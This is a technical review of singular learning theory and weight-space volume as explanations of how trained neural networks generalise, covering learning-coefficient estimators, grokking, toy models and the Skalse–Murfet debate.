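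Larsson divides the perfect solutions into groups with the same $\lambda$ and multiplicity. He proves that the Dirichlet form, which encodes the random motion, converges on each group to a form that describes motion within that group as the temperature falls. The limiting motion can leave a group only at the edge of the region under study or by reaching a more singular group, one with lower $\lambda$ or with equal $\lambda$ and higher multiplicity. He does not prove that the Langevin process itself converges to this motion, or that the motions on separate groups can combine into a single process.

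The theorem's Langevin dynamics also differ from the training of real networks in several ways. The theorem does not cover uneven noise or networks with ReLU units, which are not analytic. It concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas the free energy formula uses the $\lambda$ of the loss on unlimited fresh data. The motion is also slow. At learning rate $\eta$, one unit of time in the limit corresponds to about $1/\eta^2$ steps, which is a million steps when $\eta = 0.001$.

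A more basic problem is that SGD's noise can vanish. If the training loss is a squared error and reaches zero, the gradient of every example is also zero, so ordinary SGD that starts at a perfect solution never moves. Larsson's mechanism therefore needs noise from another source, such as the artificial noise in SGLD or training labels that change at random. The mechanism might also affect SGD to some extent as it approaches the set of perfect solutions, but the theorem does not cover that part of training.

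### Entropy in function space

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, describe training by the function that the network computes instead of its weights. For squared-error loss without noise, the difference $e$ between the network's outputs and the targets follows the equation

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-Me.$$

The operator $M$ depends on how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, and it changes during training. If $M$ has eigenvalue 10 in one direction of function space and 1 in another, the network corrects errors ten times as fast in the first direction.

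A second operator, $Q$, describes how quickly the volume of weights falls off as the function changes in a given direction. Directions with small $Q$ are cheap in entropy, because many weight settings still give the changed function. With training noise of variance $s^2$, the free energy includes the term

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\ln\det(M^{-1}+Q).$$

Suppose $M$ has eigenvalues 10 and 1 and $Q$ has eigenvalues 0.1 and 2. If the fast direction, where $M$ has eigenvalue 10, has the smaller eigenvalue of $Q$, the determinant is $(0.1+0.1)(1+2)=0.6$. If it has the larger one, the determinant is $(0.1+2)(1+0.1)=2.31$. The first arrangement has lower free energy, so the noise favours networks that learn fastest in the directions with the most volume. For ReLU networks, the researchers argue that smooth changes to the function correspond to small eigenvalues of $Q$, because they require little rearrangement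 of the boundaries where units switch on and off. The theory would then explain why networks learn smooth functions quickly even as $M$ changes.

These results require noise that is equally strong in all directions of function space, and a network that meets certain statistical conditions. Randomly perturbing the labels can produce such noise if the perturbations are much larger than the network's errors. Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary batch noise is different because it depends on the remaining errors and acts in a limited number of directions. Applying the theory to a real network would also require measuring $Q$, which means measuring how volume varies between neighbouring functions.

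The entropic preference is proportional to $s^2$, so it disappears in training without noise. In the binary-weight experiments of Pakman and colleagues, gradient descent had no batch noise because it used the full training set at every step, yet it still predicted better than random sampling. The entropic preference may add to the bias of training, but it cannot explain the advantage of gradient descent in those experiments.

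## What measurements on trained networks show

Researchers can measure the region around a single trained solution, although nobody can calculate a large network's free energy exactly. To estimate λ, they sample weights near the solution and measure how much the loss rises. To estimate volume, they measure how far the weights can move in random directions before the network's behaviour changes. Both estimates often distinguish networks that generalise well from those that don't, but the evidence that they predict which solution training will find is weaker.

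### Estimating λ by sampling

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ at trained weights $w^*$ with the formula

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here $L_n$ is again the average training loss and β is an inverse temperature. The average runs over weights drawn from

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right),$$

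where the term with γ keeps the samples close to $w^*$.

The formula comes from the free energy near the solution, which is about $n\beta L_n(w^*)+\lambda\log(n\beta)$ at inverse temperature $\beta$. The derivative of the free energy with respect to $\beta$ is $n$ times the average sampled loss, and the derivative of the approximation is $nL_n(w^*)+\lambda/\beta$. Equating the two gives the estimator. Lau and colleagues set $\beta=1/\log n$, following Watanabe. With 50,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 4,620, so if the sampled weights' average loss is 0.1 higher than the solution's, $\hat\lambda$ is about 462.

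The choice of γ affects the answer. If the loss near $w^*$ is quadratic, with curvature $h_i$ in direction $i$, then

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i+\gamma}.$$

Every direction with positive curvature adds ½ to the true λ, but flatter directions add less to the estimate. With $n\beta=4{,}620$ and $\gamma=100$, directions with curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 add 0.49, 0.16 and 0.002. With $\gamma=1$, they add 0.50, 0.49 and 0.16. The estimate therefore counts the directions in which the data constrain the weights more tightly than γ does.

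The samples come from SGLD, which is SGD with added artificial noise. With step size ε, a direction with curvature $h$ becomes unstable once $\epsilon(n\beta h+\gamma)$ exceeds 4, so the sharpest direction limits the step size, and flat directions then need many steps. If the sharpest curvature is 100, ε must stay below about 0.0000087. With $\gamma=1$, a direction where $n\beta h=\gamma$ then needs about 58,000 steps to reach 63% of its final variance. A shorter run underestimates that direction's contribution.

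In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested the estimator on models with known λ. For products of two matrices with inner dimension $r$ and outer dimension 100, the theoretical value is $100r-0.5r^2$. A quadratic fitted to the estimates had the terms $87.3r-0.43r^2$, so its coefficients were about 13% and 14% too small.

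For polynomials of degree $d$, the estimates also fell below the theoretical $d/2$, which can be explained by the formula for γ. On inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the curvature for the coefficient of $x^{10}$ is proportional to the average of $x^{20}$, about $5\times10^{-8}$, which is too small for the estimator to detect with 500 examples and $\gamma=1$. The degrees also went up to 1,000, and 500 examples constrain at most 500 combinations of coefficients, so $\hat\lambda$ near a minimum could not have gone much above 250. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials can agree when their inputs are limited to a short interval, which would make the model singular, but two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points and so cannot agree on a whole interval.

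Comparing estimates between similar networks can still be useful if the estimator settings are the same. Lau and colleagues report accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where theoretical values exist. They also trained ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower $\hat\lambda$ and higher test accuracy. The training losses were all close to zero, so they did not show this difference. However, these training settings might lower λ and improve accuracy through separate mechanisms, which the experiment does not rule out.

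### Volume along random directions

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the probability that a random initialisation falls in a neighbourhood of the trained weights. This neighbourhood, a star domain, contains every point reachable from the trained weights in a straight line without the network's outputs changing too much on the way. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the original and changed networks, usually with a limit of 0.01 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

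For a network with $N$ weights, let $r(u)$ be the distance to the boundary in direction $u$, and let $A_N$ be the surface area of the unit sphere in $N$ dimensions. The ordinary volume is

$$V=\frac{A_N}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[r(u)^N\right],$$

where the average is over random directions. The power $N$ makes this average very hard to estimate. With 3.4 million weights, a direction in which the boundary is 10% further away contributes about $10^{140{,}000}$ times as much. A few long directions can contain nearly all the volume, and random sampling will almost certainly miss them.

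To find more of the long directions, Scherlis and Belrose use importance sampling, which draws some outcomes more often and then corrects for having done so. They multiply each random direction $u_i$ by a matrix $P$ with determinant 1 that stretches the directions in which they expect the neighbourhood to be long. Writing $v_i=Pu_i$ and $\hat v_i=v_i/|v_i|$, the corrected estimate from $k$ samples is

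$$\hat V=\frac{A_N}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{r(\hat v_i)^N}{|v_i|^N}.$$

For example, an ellipse with half-widths 10 and 0.1 has area π. In a direction halfway between its axes, $r^2$ is about 0.02, so a sample in that direction gives an area estimate 50 times too small. If $P$ stretches one axis by 10 and shrinks the other to a tenth, then $r(\hat v)=|v|$ in every direction, and each sample gives the exact area. For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose construct $P$ from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser stores. They also replace ordinary volume with probability under the initialisation distribution, because some neighbourhoods extend infinitely in directions that do not affect the outputs.

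The estimator is unbiased and never negative, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being more than 1,000 times too large. But it can easily be far too small. Scherlis and Belrose therefore choose the matrix that gives the largest estimate. They estimate that the chance of randomly drawing Pythia 31M, a small language model, is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

They interpret the negative logarithm of this probability as the network's information content. It comes to about 39 bits per weight, but ordinary storage can specify the network almost exactly with only 32. Either the probability estimate is much too low, or the trained weights lie so far in the tails of the initialisation distribution that using it to encode them is inefficient.

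Scherlis and Belrose made two predictions:

- Among networks with low training loss, those that generalise better should have larger neighbourhoods.
- The neighbourhood should usually shrink during training, because the network's description gets longer as it learns.

They tested the prediction about generalisation on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one version by rewarding errors on a held-out set, as in the experiment that Belrose and Pope cite. The poisoned network had a larger neighbourhood than the unpoisoned one for much of training, but ended with a smaller one, as predicted. The order reversed after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the test set and the poison set also began to diverge strongly.

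The volume also shrank during training for both ConvNeXt and Pythia. This is weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis, because training that lengthens the weight vector moves it away from the centre of a Gaussian prior, which lowers the neighbourhood's probability even if its shape does not change.

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit ε on the divergence, the estimated volume grew roughly like $\epsilon^{N/2}$, as it would in a regular model, whereas estimates of λ are usually well below $N/2$. They attribute this difference to their use of divergence instead of loss, or to the Gaussian prior. The estimation method could also be the cause. If only one of the $N$ weights affects the outputs, a random direction almost always changes that weight a little, so the distance to the boundary is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. The estimate depends on the $N$th power of this distance, which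 is proportional to $\epsilon^{N/2}$, but the true volume inside a bounded region is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. The estimator can therefore make a singular network look regular unless the matrix $P$ captures the flat directions.

### Sharp minima and the amount of data

Larger neighbourhoods do not always generalise better. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found that training on more data led to smaller neighbourhoods on image tasks. They trained networks on different fractions of a data set, then measured each neighbourhood as the volume around the solution within which the average loss on a chosen subset stayed below 0.1. On MNIST, a fully connected network reached 67.5% test accuracy after training on 60 images and 97.7% after training on all 60,000. Both networks fitted the 60 images, but the more accurate one had the smaller volume when the loss included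 only those images.

Training on 60 images could therefore end at the better solution, but that solution occupies much less volume than the poor one. Adding images removes the poor solution, which misclassifies them, but only shrinks the better one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the solution found with a given amount of data occupied more volume, measured on that data, than the solutions found with more data.

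The furthest distance to the boundary followed a power law in the number of examples. For the MNIST network, ten times as much data shortened this distance by 34%, which in a network with 100,000 weights would reduce the volume by a factor of about $10^{18{,}000}$. The same increase in data shortened it by only 18% for a convolutional network on MNIST and by 54% for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10. The distance tended to shrink less for architectures and training methods that did better with a given amount of data.

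Fan and colleagues also confirmed some of the usual evidence for flat minima. Adding a small number of wrongly labelled images reduced the volume much more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. When the data were fixed, smaller batches and sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat regions, both gave larger volumes and better test accuracy. Volume is therefore a reasonable guide for comparing networks trained on the same data, but not networks trained on different amounts of data.

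Training usually found the largest solutions, but there were exceptions. On modular arithmetic and on separating two spirals of points, with enough data, it sometimes found smaller solutions than it did with more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many of these small solutions that together they fill more space. This is possible because the volume hypothesis is about total volume. But if this explanation is correct, the volume around a single solution can't refute the hypothesis or strongly support it.

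### The toy model of superposition

A stricter test uses a model small enough for exact calculation. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, study a network that compresses six numbers into two and then tries to recover them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx+b).$$

Only one of the six inputs is non-zero at a time, and its value is between 0 and 1. Each input has its own column of $W$, which is a vector in the plane. The network can represent more inputs than it has dimensions because these vectors can point in different directions. Researchers call this superposition.

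In many solutions, the arrows form a regular polygon. In the pentagon, five arrows have equal lengths and are evenly spaced. The sixth has length zero, and the network always outputs zero for the sixth input. In a variant, the network instead always outputs 1/12, the average value of that input. In the hexagon, the network represents all six inputs.

| Solution | λ | Average squared error |
|---|---:|---:|
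| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with constant output | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Each of these values of λ is half the number of constrained directions in parameter space. The network has 18 parameters (twelve entries of $W$ and six biases). Rotating all the arrows together has no effect, so the hexagon has 17 constrained directions and $\lambda=8.5$. In the pentagon, small changes to the sixth arrow and its negative bias also have no effect, which frees three more parameters and leaves 14 constrained directions, so $\lambda=7$.

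Chen and colleagues use a probability model in which the energy per example is half the squared error. If the constant terms are ignored, the free energies of the pentagon and hexagon are equal at about 1,010 examples. The posterior favours the simpler pentagon below that number and the hexagon above it. A difference of 3 between the constant terms would shift this point by roughly 340 examples. The pentagon with constant output has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss, so its free energy is higher at any number of examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for different numbers of examples and confirmed the main switch that the theory predicts.

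They then trained the same model with SGD. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly when the arrangement of the arrows changed, for example when a polygon gained a corner. At each drop, $\hat\lambda$ jumped up, so it rose in steps over training while the loss fell in steps.

### Are the two staircases related?

Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that a switch in the posterior underlies each sudden change during training. But the posterior switches as the number of examples grows, whereas the network changes over the course of SGD while the data distribution stays the same. The same solutions may appear in both processes for different reasons.

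Deep linear networks show how. These networks multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear units between them. Levine recounts a result of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for suitable small starting weights and gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. For two layers, the network learns each direction of the target matrix separately, and the learned strength $a$ of a direction with singular value $s$ follows

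$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),$$

where τ sets the time scale. If $a$ starts at 0.001, a direction with $s=1$ reaches half its final strength at about $3.5\tau$, and one with $s=0.5$ at about $6.2\tau$. The network learns the directions one after another, so the loss falls in steps and the number of learned directions rises in steps. There is no noise, and nothing samples from a posterior.

As the amount of data grows, a Bayesian learner would acquire these directions in the same order. The direction with the largest singular value reduces the loss most, so it becomes worth including first if each direction adds about the same amount to λ. The order of the steps therefore cannot show whether SGD follows the posterior.

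Levine lists the relation between the staircases as an open problem, "Opposing staircases", and points out that even the definition of λ is in doubt here. Each level stretch in a deep linear network lies near a saddle, a point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The definition of the local λ assumes a minimum, where the volume of weights with nearly the same or lower loss shrinks to zero as the tolerance does. At a saddle that volume does not shrink to zero, because some nearby weights have a clearly lower loss. If the sampler finds enough of these weights, $\hat\lambda$ can be negative. Levine suggests counting only the weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. The problem is then to prove or refute that the quantity defined this way rises at each step.

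### Modular addition

Modular addition is a harder test because training can find a solution that memorises before it finds one that generalises. The network learns to add two numbers modulo a prime $p$ from part of the addition table. It soon fits the training pairs but does poorly on the rest. Much later, when the training loss is already low, test accuracy rises sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Networks that generalise often represent the numbers as sine and cosine waves, which lets them add numbers by adding angles.

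Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob measured $\hat\lambda$ for such networks and, according to Lakkapragada, found that it grew linearly with $p$ in those that generalise. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob says $\hat\lambda$ tracks the description length of the learned algorithm in both generalising and memorising networks. A memorising network must store an answer for each training pair, and the number of pairs grows like $p^2$. A generalising network can instead use tables of wave values, whose size is proportional to $p$ for a fixed number of neurons. The description-length account therefore favours generalisation when $p$ is large.

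A solution with a lower λ does not necessarily use the wave algorithm. Levine poses as a separate open problem whether the exact solutions with the lowest λ always assign one frequency to each active neuron. A small open case is $p=5$ with nine neurons.

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy predicts when grokking happens. The study trained 500 networks to add modulo 53 using 40% of the addition table, and 168 grokked. The hypothesis is based on Arrhenius's law from chemistry, which says that the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with the energy barrier. Lakkapragada replaced the barrier with the difference in free energy between the network before and after grokking. The fit was poor, and the fitted line sloped in the opposite direction from the formula as printed, although Lakkapragada calls the result consistent with the hypothesis. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition,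 the sign of the slope depended on how the analysis identified the sudden drops in loss.

Even a good theory of free energy might fail this test, because how hard it is to move from one solution to another depends on the height of the barrier between them, which the difference in their free energies does not determine. Lakkapragada lists estimating these barriers as future work.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* also uses modular addition to argue that no single singularity controls the free energy. It describes an analysis based on mean-field theory, which replaces the interactions of many parts with their average effect. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) likewise treats grokking as an abrupt phase transition, like water freezing. In the mean-field picture, each neuron's weights are approximately an independent draw from a common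 distribution ρ, and the network is correct because the errors of many neurons average out.

In outline, we can replace the search over weights with a search over distributions. The chance that $H$ neurons drawn from the prior π happen to look like draws from ρ is about $e^{-H\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)}$. The free energy is then roughly

$$F\approx\min_\rho\left[nL(\rho)+H\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)\right],$$

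where $L(\rho)$ is the loss of a network whose neurons follow ρ. Suppose a distribution of useful neurons costs 3 more per neuron than the prior. With 1,000 neurons, the total cost is 3,000. If these neurons lower the loss by 0.5 per example, the posterior switches to them at 6,000 examples. The switch is abrupt, as in the comparison of two minima, but here the cost comes from the number of neurons.

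In singular learning theory, λ is always a rational number. Vaintrob reports that the main term of the mean-field free energy is a numerical integral over the neurons' distribution, which in general is not rational. Experiments with Langevin sampling agree with the mean-field predictions. In an idealised version, these predictions hold until the number of examples is exponential in the number of neurons. In that range, $\hat\lambda$ still measures how much the loss rises at a given temperature, but it is not the exponent of any singularity.

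The two free-energy accounts also don't specify how training moves from the memorising solution to the generalising one. The change could be sudden, as when water just below its freezing point stays liquid until a crystal happens to form and then freezes quickly. It could also be gradual, as in a glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast to reach its most stable arrangement and then relaxes very slowly. If memorising networks resemble glass, they should drift steadily towards generalisation even while test accuracy stays flat.

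Fan and colleagues found that training their modular arithmetic networks for 5,000 epochs instead of 500 barely changed the training loss but greatly raised test accuracy. The volume around the solution shrank throughout, including while accuracy was flat. This steady drift counts against the idea that the network wanders at random until it reaches a large region that generalises. Their optimiser, AdamW, applies weight decay, which could drive such a drift after the loss has levelled off.

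The shrinking volume is consistent with a lower λ for generalising networks, because a smaller region can have a lower λ. But it means that local volume alone cannot explain why training moves from the memorising solution to the generalising one.

### Changing the data to change the solution

In an intervention, researchers use the theory to choose new training data and then check whether training finds a different solution. Wang and Murfet did this with susceptibilities, which measure how the region around a solution responds when one training example gets more weight. For an example $x$ with loss $\ell_x$, the susceptibility of a solution is

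$$\chi_x=-\mathrm{Cov}\left[L(w),\ \ell_x(w)-L(w)\right],$$

where $w$ varies over samples near the solution. A positive value means that the weights best suited to $x$ tend to do worse overall. Giving $x$ more weight then pulls the samples towards a higher overall loss, which raises the estimated λ of the solution.

Wang and Murfet began with a language model with three million weights that learns an induction circuit, a mechanism for continuing repeated text. If "the cat" occurs earlier in a passage and "the" appears again, the circuit predicts "cat". They used susceptibilities to find the tokens (pieces of text) most closely tied to this circuit, then trained new models with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Removing the tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them more weight made it form earlier. This shows that researchers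 can use susceptibilities to find the relevant data. But any theory of learning would predict that a network does not learn to continue repetitions if doing so does not reduce its loss.

Their other experiment is more informative because the training data fit two rules equally well. Transformers had to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training set left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested, so a network could classify every training example correctly by either checking the nesting or just comparing the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, because it accepts them only if it relies on the counts.

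Both rules give zero training loss, so according to the free energy formula, the posterior should favour the one with lower λ. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and looked for examples that would affect the two rules differently. They found two types and generated more of each:

- "Almost nested" sequences, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Giving them more weight should raise the λ of the nesting rule.
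- "Almost equal" sequences, such as ")())()", have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets are ahead for much of the sequence. Giving them more weight should raise the λ of the counting rule.

All of these sequences fail both rules, so adding them provides no evidence about which rule is right. For each data set, Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks, using ten random starts and ten orderings of the data, and tested them on the omitted sequences.

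| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---:|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Both sets of sequences shifted the results in the intended direction. With the "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count, and with the "almost equal" ones, more networks than before learned to check nesting.

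The measurements of $\hat\lambda$ matched the design for only one type of sequence. The "almost nested" sequences raised $\hat\lambda$ for networks that check nesting and barely changed it for networks that count, as planned. The "almost equal" sequences should have raised it for networks that count, but they lowered it for all networks, and most for those that check nesting. The difference between the rules still changed in favour of nesting, but not for the reason that led Wang and Murfet to choose the data. They suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for susceptibilities, which describe the response to very small changes.

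They regard the results as further evidence that SGD favours the solutions that the posterior favours. However, the mixture of rules learned on the original data makes it unlikely that SGD samples exactly from the posterior. If each network followed one rule perfectly, about 31% would have learned nesting. For the posterior to give that share, the free energies of the two rules would have to differ by only 0.8. With 100,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ would change the odds by a factor of 100,000, so the posterior would normally concentrate almost entirely on one rule. The experiment supports the weaker claim that lowering one rule's λ relative to the other's makes training more likely to find that rule.

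Learning speed could also explain the results without the posterior. In an "almost nested" sequence, the nesting goes wrong only at the end, so the sequence gives little help to a network that is starting to check nesting, but the final count is a clear signal. In an "almost equal" sequence, the nesting is wrong for much of the sequence, so a network can easily reject it by checking nesting. Each kind of data may therefore help gradient descent learn one rule sooner. To separate the explanations, researchers would need data that change λ in one direction and learning speed in the other.

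The method also requires networks that already follow each rule, because it computes susceptibilities by sampling around those networks. Wang and Murfet had such networks because ordinary training produces both rules. They could not have used the method if training had never produced the rule they wanted.

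## Do these accounts explain generalisation?

Researchers use volume and free energy to explain why trained networks predict well on new data. Written out in full, the explanation has three premises:

1. Training favours solutions with large volume or low free energy.
2. Such solutions compute simple functions.
3. Simple functions suit the tasks that people give to networks.

Trained networks should generalise if training samples functions from the posterior, the posterior favours simple functions, and the task calls for a simple function. The first premise is at best roughly true, because training resembles random sampling on some tasks and departs from it on others. Even a learner that sampled exactly from the posterior could generalise badly if the posterior favoured complicated functions or the task called for one.

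### A model biased towards complicated functions

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argues that a low learning coefficient λ need not go with a simple function. His counterexample is a polynomial whose coefficients are products of different numbers of weights:

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

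Skalse's original formula had the parameters the other way around, with a single weight for the constant term. He corrected it after a commenter pointed out that this arrangement favoured the constant function.

Suppose the only training example is $f(1)=1$. The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit it, and the constant seems the most natural guess. Skalse says $x^4$ has the lowest λ, because more directions in weight space leave the function unchanged.

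The rules for λ give a different answer. If the loss measures how far the model is from one of these functions at all inputs, it behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. No two coefficients share a weight, so their contributions to λ add. Each coefficient contributes ½, whether it must equal 0 or 1 and however many weights are multiplied to form it, so all five functions have $\lambda=\frac52$.

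The five functions differ only in the multiplicity $m$, which is 7 for the constant function $1$, 8 for $x$, 9 for $x^2$, 10 for $x^3$ and 11 for $x^4$. The extra directions that Skalse counts around $x^4$ lie at crossings, where several weights are zero and you can change some of them, but not all at once, without changing the function. At a typical solution, both $1$ and $x^4$ leave ten directions free. The volume near $x^4$ is larger than the volume near $1$ by a factor that grows only like the fourth power of a logarithm.

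A smaller model makes Skalse's point properly:

$$f(x)=a^5+bx^4.$$

Near $f=1$, the errors in both coefficients are proportional to the changes in $a$ and $b$, so $\lambda=1$. Near $f=x^4$, the weight $a$ is close to zero and its squared error is $a^{10}$, which contributes only $\frac1{10}$ to $\lambda$, so $\lambda=0.6$, which is lower than at $f=1$ even though $x^4$ is the more complicated function.

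Suppose every weight is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, and a weight setting counts as near a function if all its coefficients are within the tolerance of the function's. The table gives the volume near $x^4$ divided by the volume near $1$.

| Tolerance | 15-weight polynomial | $a^5+bx^4$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 51 | 199 |
| 0.001 | 122 | 1,256 |
| 0.000001 | 789 | 315,000 |

The logarithmic advantage in Skalse's model is large enough to matter, but it grows far more slowly than the advantage from a lower λ. The two-weight model also has no redundancy, since exactly one setting of the weights produces each function it can compute. Its λ is low because $a^5$ is extremely flat near zero.

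With Skalse's single training example, the free energy formula does not distinguish the five functions. The example fixes only $f(1)$, and changing $\theta_1$ always changes $f(1)$, so the fitting weights form a smooth surface with $\lambda=\frac12$ everywhere, even if the measurement at $x=1$ is repeated a million times. The volume of weights near $x^4$ favours it, and that volume depends on the prior and the parameter-function map. Skalse is therefore right to conclude more generally that one cannot infer from the free energy formula alone how a learner will fill in the gaps between its data.

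Skalse also doubts that crossings matter much when the loss is not analytic, as in ReLU networks. His example is the loss $\min(|x|,|y|)$, which is zero on the same two crossing axes as $x^2y^2$. With $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, the square where $|x|$ and $|y|$ are both below 0.1 holds about 10% of the nearly optimal volume at every small tolerance. For $x^2y^2$, that share grows towards 100% as the tolerance falls. This objection also weakens his own polynomial example, in which the advantage of $x^4$ comes entirely from crossings.

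### What defenders of the theory concede

Daniel Murfet replied to Skalse by separating two questions. One is how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, given that criteria such as the BIC penalise every weight. The other is why neural networks, out of all such models, generalise well in practice.

Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering how generalisation is possible. Skalse's 15-weight polynomial illustrates why. It has $\lambda=\frac52$, the same as an ordinary polynomial of degree four, which has only five coefficients. Both have an expected excess loss of about $2.5/n$ when averaged over the posterior, so the ten additional weights don't increase the loss to leading order. For the small Inception network with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 images, using half the number of weights as λ would give an excess loss of 16.5 per image, when guessing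 at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. An excess of 0.1 would require a λ of about 5,000, which singular learning theory permits but classical parameter counting does not.

Murfet conceded that the theory gives no deep reason why neural networks in particular do well. The results specific to networks covered a few cases, such as shallow networks with tanh or ReLU units and deep linear networks. He said researchers do not understand what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a data set "natural". Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some introductory posts had led readers to think the theory had settled the matter.

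He still sees progress in reducing the question to why networks on natural data have a low best loss, a low λ and a low singular fluctuation. This replaces a vague question with quantities we can try to measure. But λ depends on the task as well as the architecture, so asking why it is low for natural data involves both the premise about simple functions and the premise about real tasks.

Jesse Hoogland, who works on applying the theory to AI safety, objected that the polynomial is a pathological example. Its symmetries are generic, meaning they exist everywhere in weight space. For instance, one can always double $\theta_2$ and halve $\theta_3$ without changing the function. Networks also have local symmetries, which exist only at certain weights. In a ReLU network with one input, the function consists of straight pieces joined at bends. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between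 them disappears, and its position can move freely until it reaches the next bend. Hoogland expects simple functions to have more of this freedom.

One can check this in a network with ten units, each of which adds a bend with an adjustable position and change of slope. To produce a function with ten separate bends, all 20 numbers must be right, so $\lambda=10$. For a function with one bend, the other nine units can have zero change of slope and any position, so only 11 numbers must be right and $\lambda$ is at most 5.5. If complexity means the number of bends, the simpler function here does have the lower $\lambda$. But a regular zigzag with ten bends still has $\lambda=10$, although a very short program can draw it.

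Hoogland's distinction does not fully answer the objection based on the polynomial. The crossings that favour $x^4$ are local too, since they exist only where some of the weights are zero. Skalse answered that the link between simplicity and local freedom is probably real in neural networks but depends on how the functions are parameterised. The model $a^5+bx^4$ supports his view. Both sides therefore expect λ and simplicity to be correlated in networks, but they disagree about how much of the explanation the theory supplies.

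Dmitry Vaintrob questioned whether simplicity in Skalse's sense is the right standard. He argued that we should judge λ by what it predicts about a given loss landscape. He compared this to predicting the path of light through a medium, which is an achievement even though the locally fastest path that light takes need not be the simplest. This is a good defence of λ as a tool for studying learning, but it doesn't help to explain generalisation, because a learner that reliably finds the lowest λ can still predict badly if the landscape favours unsuitable functions.

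A commenter from the University of Amsterdam objected that the theory does not ignore the parameter-function map, because λ is calculated from the map, the true distribution and the prior. Both descriptions are accurate, since the theorems hold for any suitable map but calculating λ requires a particular one. Whatever makes neural networks special must therefore enter the theory through the value of λ, which nobody can yet calculate exactly for large nonlinear networks.

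### Simple functions and real tasks

Even if training does find simple functions, whether they predict well depends on the task. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can succeed on all tasks. In the version Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, every learning algorithm has some data distribution on which it will probably learn a bad classifier.

Suppose a learner of 7-bit Boolean functions sees 64 of the 128 outputs. Its error on the rest, averaged over all $2^{128}$ possible targets, is exactly one half, for the same reason that a uniform draw over functions cannot generalise. A learner that does better on simple targets must therefore do worse on others. But at most about one function in 270 million has a complexity below 100 bits. If the error on all of these were 5%, the average error on the others would rise above 50% by less than a millionth of a percentage point. A simplicity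 bias can therefore greatly reduce the error on simple targets while barely raising the average error on the others, but the theorems give no reason to expect that the targets a learner meets will be simple.

Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the functions. Suppose a second network runs the first and flips its output wherever a fixed random table $r$ of 128 zeros and ones, one for each input, is 1. Each function in the first network has a flipped partner in the second with the same volume, λ and free energy. If the first network can learn "output the first bit" from a few examples, the second can learn "output the first bit, flipped according to $r$" from just as few. But the second cannot learn "output the first bit" from so few, because the network inside it would have to learn a random-looking function.

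A programming language with $r$ built in would give short descriptions to the functions that the second network is biased towards. Changing the language can alter a function's description length by up to a fixed number of bits, which may be around 128 here, as large as the complexity of a typical function. The reason to reject the language with $r$ built in as artificial is that real tasks do not involve $r$, which is the fact about the world that the argument was supposed to explain.

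Counting parameters does not avoid the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have one parameter but infinite capacity. For any number of suitably placed points and any labelling of them, some value of α produces that labelling.

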